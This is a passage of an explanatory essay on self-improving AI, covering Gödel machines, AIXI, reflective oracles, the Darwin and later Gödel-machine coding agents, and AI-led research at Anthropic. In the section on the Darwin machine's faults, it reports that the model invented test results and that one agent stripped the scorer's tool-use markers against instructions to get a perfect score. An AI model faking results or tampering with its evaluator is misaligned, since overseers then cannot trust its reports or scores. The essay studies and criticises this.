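Even so, a Gödel machine could cut short AIXItl's enormously long search through possible proofs. Suppose the machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, and its axioms state that pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof would show that it should abandon the search and start pressing the lever.

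### Why nobody has built one

The lever example works because somebody wrote the answer into the axioms. For a modern AI system, the axioms would have to describe a neural network with billions of weights and the people and software it deals with. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of giving a coding agent a tool that runs tests. The tool may help in one setting and confuse the agent in another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen.

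Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some improvements therefore cannot be proved beneficial, and a Gödel machine must ignore them. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much in such cases either. This reply is weak, because engineers often adopt changes that they have tested but cannot prove beneficial.

Replacing the proof searcher raises a further problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed in 2013. A consistent system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. The machine therefore cannot use the argument that a successor with the same axioms will make only good changes because everything the successor proves is true.

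The search is also very slow at the start. A Gödel machine could in principle speed up its proof searcher enormously, but it has to find the first useful proof with the searcher its builder gave it.

### Agents inside their own world

The axioms of a Gödel machine describe its own hardware and code, so it can reason about itself as a physical object. AIXI cannot do this because its hypotheses are programs that receive its actions from outside, and none of them describes the machine that computes those actions. AIXI could learn that rewards stop after certain events, but it cannot represent the reason, which is that those events destroy its computer.

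The same gap appears when two AIXI agents interact. Each considers only computable environments, but an environment that contains the other agent is incomputable. Neither agent's hypotheses include the true environment, so the guarantee that their predictions become accurate no longer applies. Game theorists say that such an agent's beliefs lack a "grain of truth".

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues propose a remedy in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent considers whole universes that each include the agent itself, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. So that these universes can also contain other agents of the same kind, they use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced this device in 2015.

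A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the two probabilities are exactly equal. It answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time. With such an oracle, agents can include one another among their hypotheses, and their predictions of one another become accurate.

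Reflective oracles make the ideal more complete but bring it no closer to a working machine, because no computer can run one. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can approach one in the limit, but its user would never know when the answers had settled, as with AIXI's predictions.

It also changes how the agent makes decisions. Because the agent predicts its own actions, its choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates when q is above about 71%. Critics object that the agent's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting earns more whatever the other does. Decision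 theorists have long debated this, and the mathematics of prediction does not settle it.

### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that edits its own code but replaces proof with experiment. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a simple file editor. The language model's weights never change. The agent can edit only the code around the model, such as its tools, instructions and working methods. Each round has four steps:

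1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, producing a child.
4. Test the child on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent with a score α (from 0 to 1) and n working children gets the weight:

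$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent. This weighting keeps the search from concentrating on the current leader. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). The agent learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part.

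| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

In the third row, the agent that writes the changes never improves, but the score on SWE-bench still rises by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary trial and error with an archive, and self-improvement added the remaining 11 points. The comparison also favours the full system, because one two-week run of it on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the versions in the second and third rows cost about $10,000 each.

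### Faults in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Choosing the best of many agents by their test scores favours lucky ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark, its score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, while the starting agent's score hardly changed, at 14.2%. The improvement is real, but about a third smaller than it first appeared.

The improvements also carried over unevenly to other language models. The agent developed on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the same model's score on Polyglot only from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three tasks. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second gain is too small to support this.

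Self-editing was also unreliable. Only 51% of the agents produced during the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

In a separate experiment, the language model sometimes wrote out a record of successful tests without running any. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their scorer inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and treated copies of these markers in the model's own text as a sign that it had invented a result. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers from its records, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the model went on inventing results. Another agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements.

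Requiring proof would not have prevented this, because if a Gödel machine's utility function were the same flawed score, removing the markers would be a provable improvement. Hiding the scorer's code from the agents made such cheating less common. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a newer system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

### Stronger successors in 2026

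Later systems mostly try to learn more from each test. The system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* estimates each agent's potential for further improvement from the agent's own results and those of its descendants, then uses these estimates to choose parents. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, its best agent, using the language model GPT-5, matched the best officially checked agents designed by people.

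*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the information an agent gets before it edits itself. The Darwin machine gives the agent one failed attempt. The Mendel machine can also compare the agent's attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with an unrelated agent's attempt at the same task. If one agent fails and the other succeeds, the difference helps to identify the cause of the failure. Liu and colleagues ran the Huxley and Mendel machines from the same starting agent, with the same small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and gave each machine 200 tests and 24 rewrites.

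| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot (60 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |

On SWE-bench, the Mendel machine leads by three tasks, which could easily be chance. Its lead on Polyglot is much larger, and the agent developed there also improved on two other benchmarks without further changes. On a harder version of SWE-bench, its score rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley machine's agent fell to 13.3%.

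The first row shows that the starting agent of 2026 already scored well above the 50% that the Darwin machine had reached after two weeks of rewriting itself, although the two studies used different samples of tasks. Better language models, which these systems do not produce, had contributed more than those two weeks of self-editing.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed another limit of the Darwin machine, whose agent cannot change the human-written procedure that proposes improvements. A hyperagent can edit that procedure as well. The design brought no advantage in coding but helped in other areas. In a test of predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing reviewing agent. The starting score was 0 because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. A version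 of the Darwin machine that researchers had adapted by hand scored 0.59, but the difference from the hyperagent's score was not statistically significant.

Hyperagents developed improvement procedures on paper reviewing and robot training, and these procedures also produced better agents for grading mathematics, a task not used to develop them. This is the closest any of these systems has come to improving its general ability to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues caution that they have not shown self-accelerating progress, and their main experiments kept the rules for testing agents and choosing parent agents fixed.

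The Red Queen Gödel Machine works on the tests themselves. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that a second agent reviews the coding agent's work before the full evaluation, and that the two agents improve together. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) stresses that this work is preliminary and that only longer runs will show how far the approach can go.

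### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies can also change the language model that these experiments leave fixed, because they train new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of the work, and people supervised what Claude led. The rise is too steep to dismiss, but a model's rating of who led a project is a rough measure, and Claude's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress.

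METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to compare the company's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

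Claude leading 26% of the work would not by itself double the speed of research. Even if that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably also speeds up the work that people lead, and other causes, such as more computing power, may contribute.

### Could the loop close the gap?

Optimists argue that each improvement makes the next one easier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on computing power grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these increase AI developers' effective computing power about elevenfold a year. If AI doubled only the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient each year, and effective computing power would grow about 34-fold.

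If the growth rate keeps rising, progress can become extremely fast. Suppose AI's abilities, measured on some scale, take 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The first ten doublings then take less than four years. If research instead gets harder and each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last, the first ten take 33 years. Genewein and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that accelerating growth would continue, since limits normally slow such growth long before it becomes infinite. But nobody knows when those limits would take effect in AI research.

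Experiments are one likely limit on self-improvement. Suppose a research project takes ten days, four for thinking and programming and six for running experiments. An AI system that did the thinking and programming instantly would make the project only 1.67 times as fast. To speed it up more, the laboratory would need more computing power or fewer experiments. If better judgement also halved the number of experiments, the project would take three days, making it 3.3 times as fast as the original.

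A central disagreement is therefore over how much judgement can save. The Mendel machine offers some evidence that it can save a lot, scoring 15 points higher than the Huxley machine on Polyglot with the same number of tests. But those tests are cheap to run and have clear answers. It is harder to test how well a system decides which idea deserves an expensive training run, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Hyperagents learned to judge research papers, but their target was to match human reviewers' decisions, so the experiment could not show whether they would judge better than people.

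No amount of self-improvement can produce AIXI, which is incomputable. A self-improvement loop could still bring practical systems much closer to the best a computer can do. The evidence from Anthropic gives good reason to expect faster progress than in 2024 and 2025. It does not yet show a loop that keeps accelerating, because METR's estimate compares only two periods, and a single increase in speed is consistent with both the four-year and the 33-year path.
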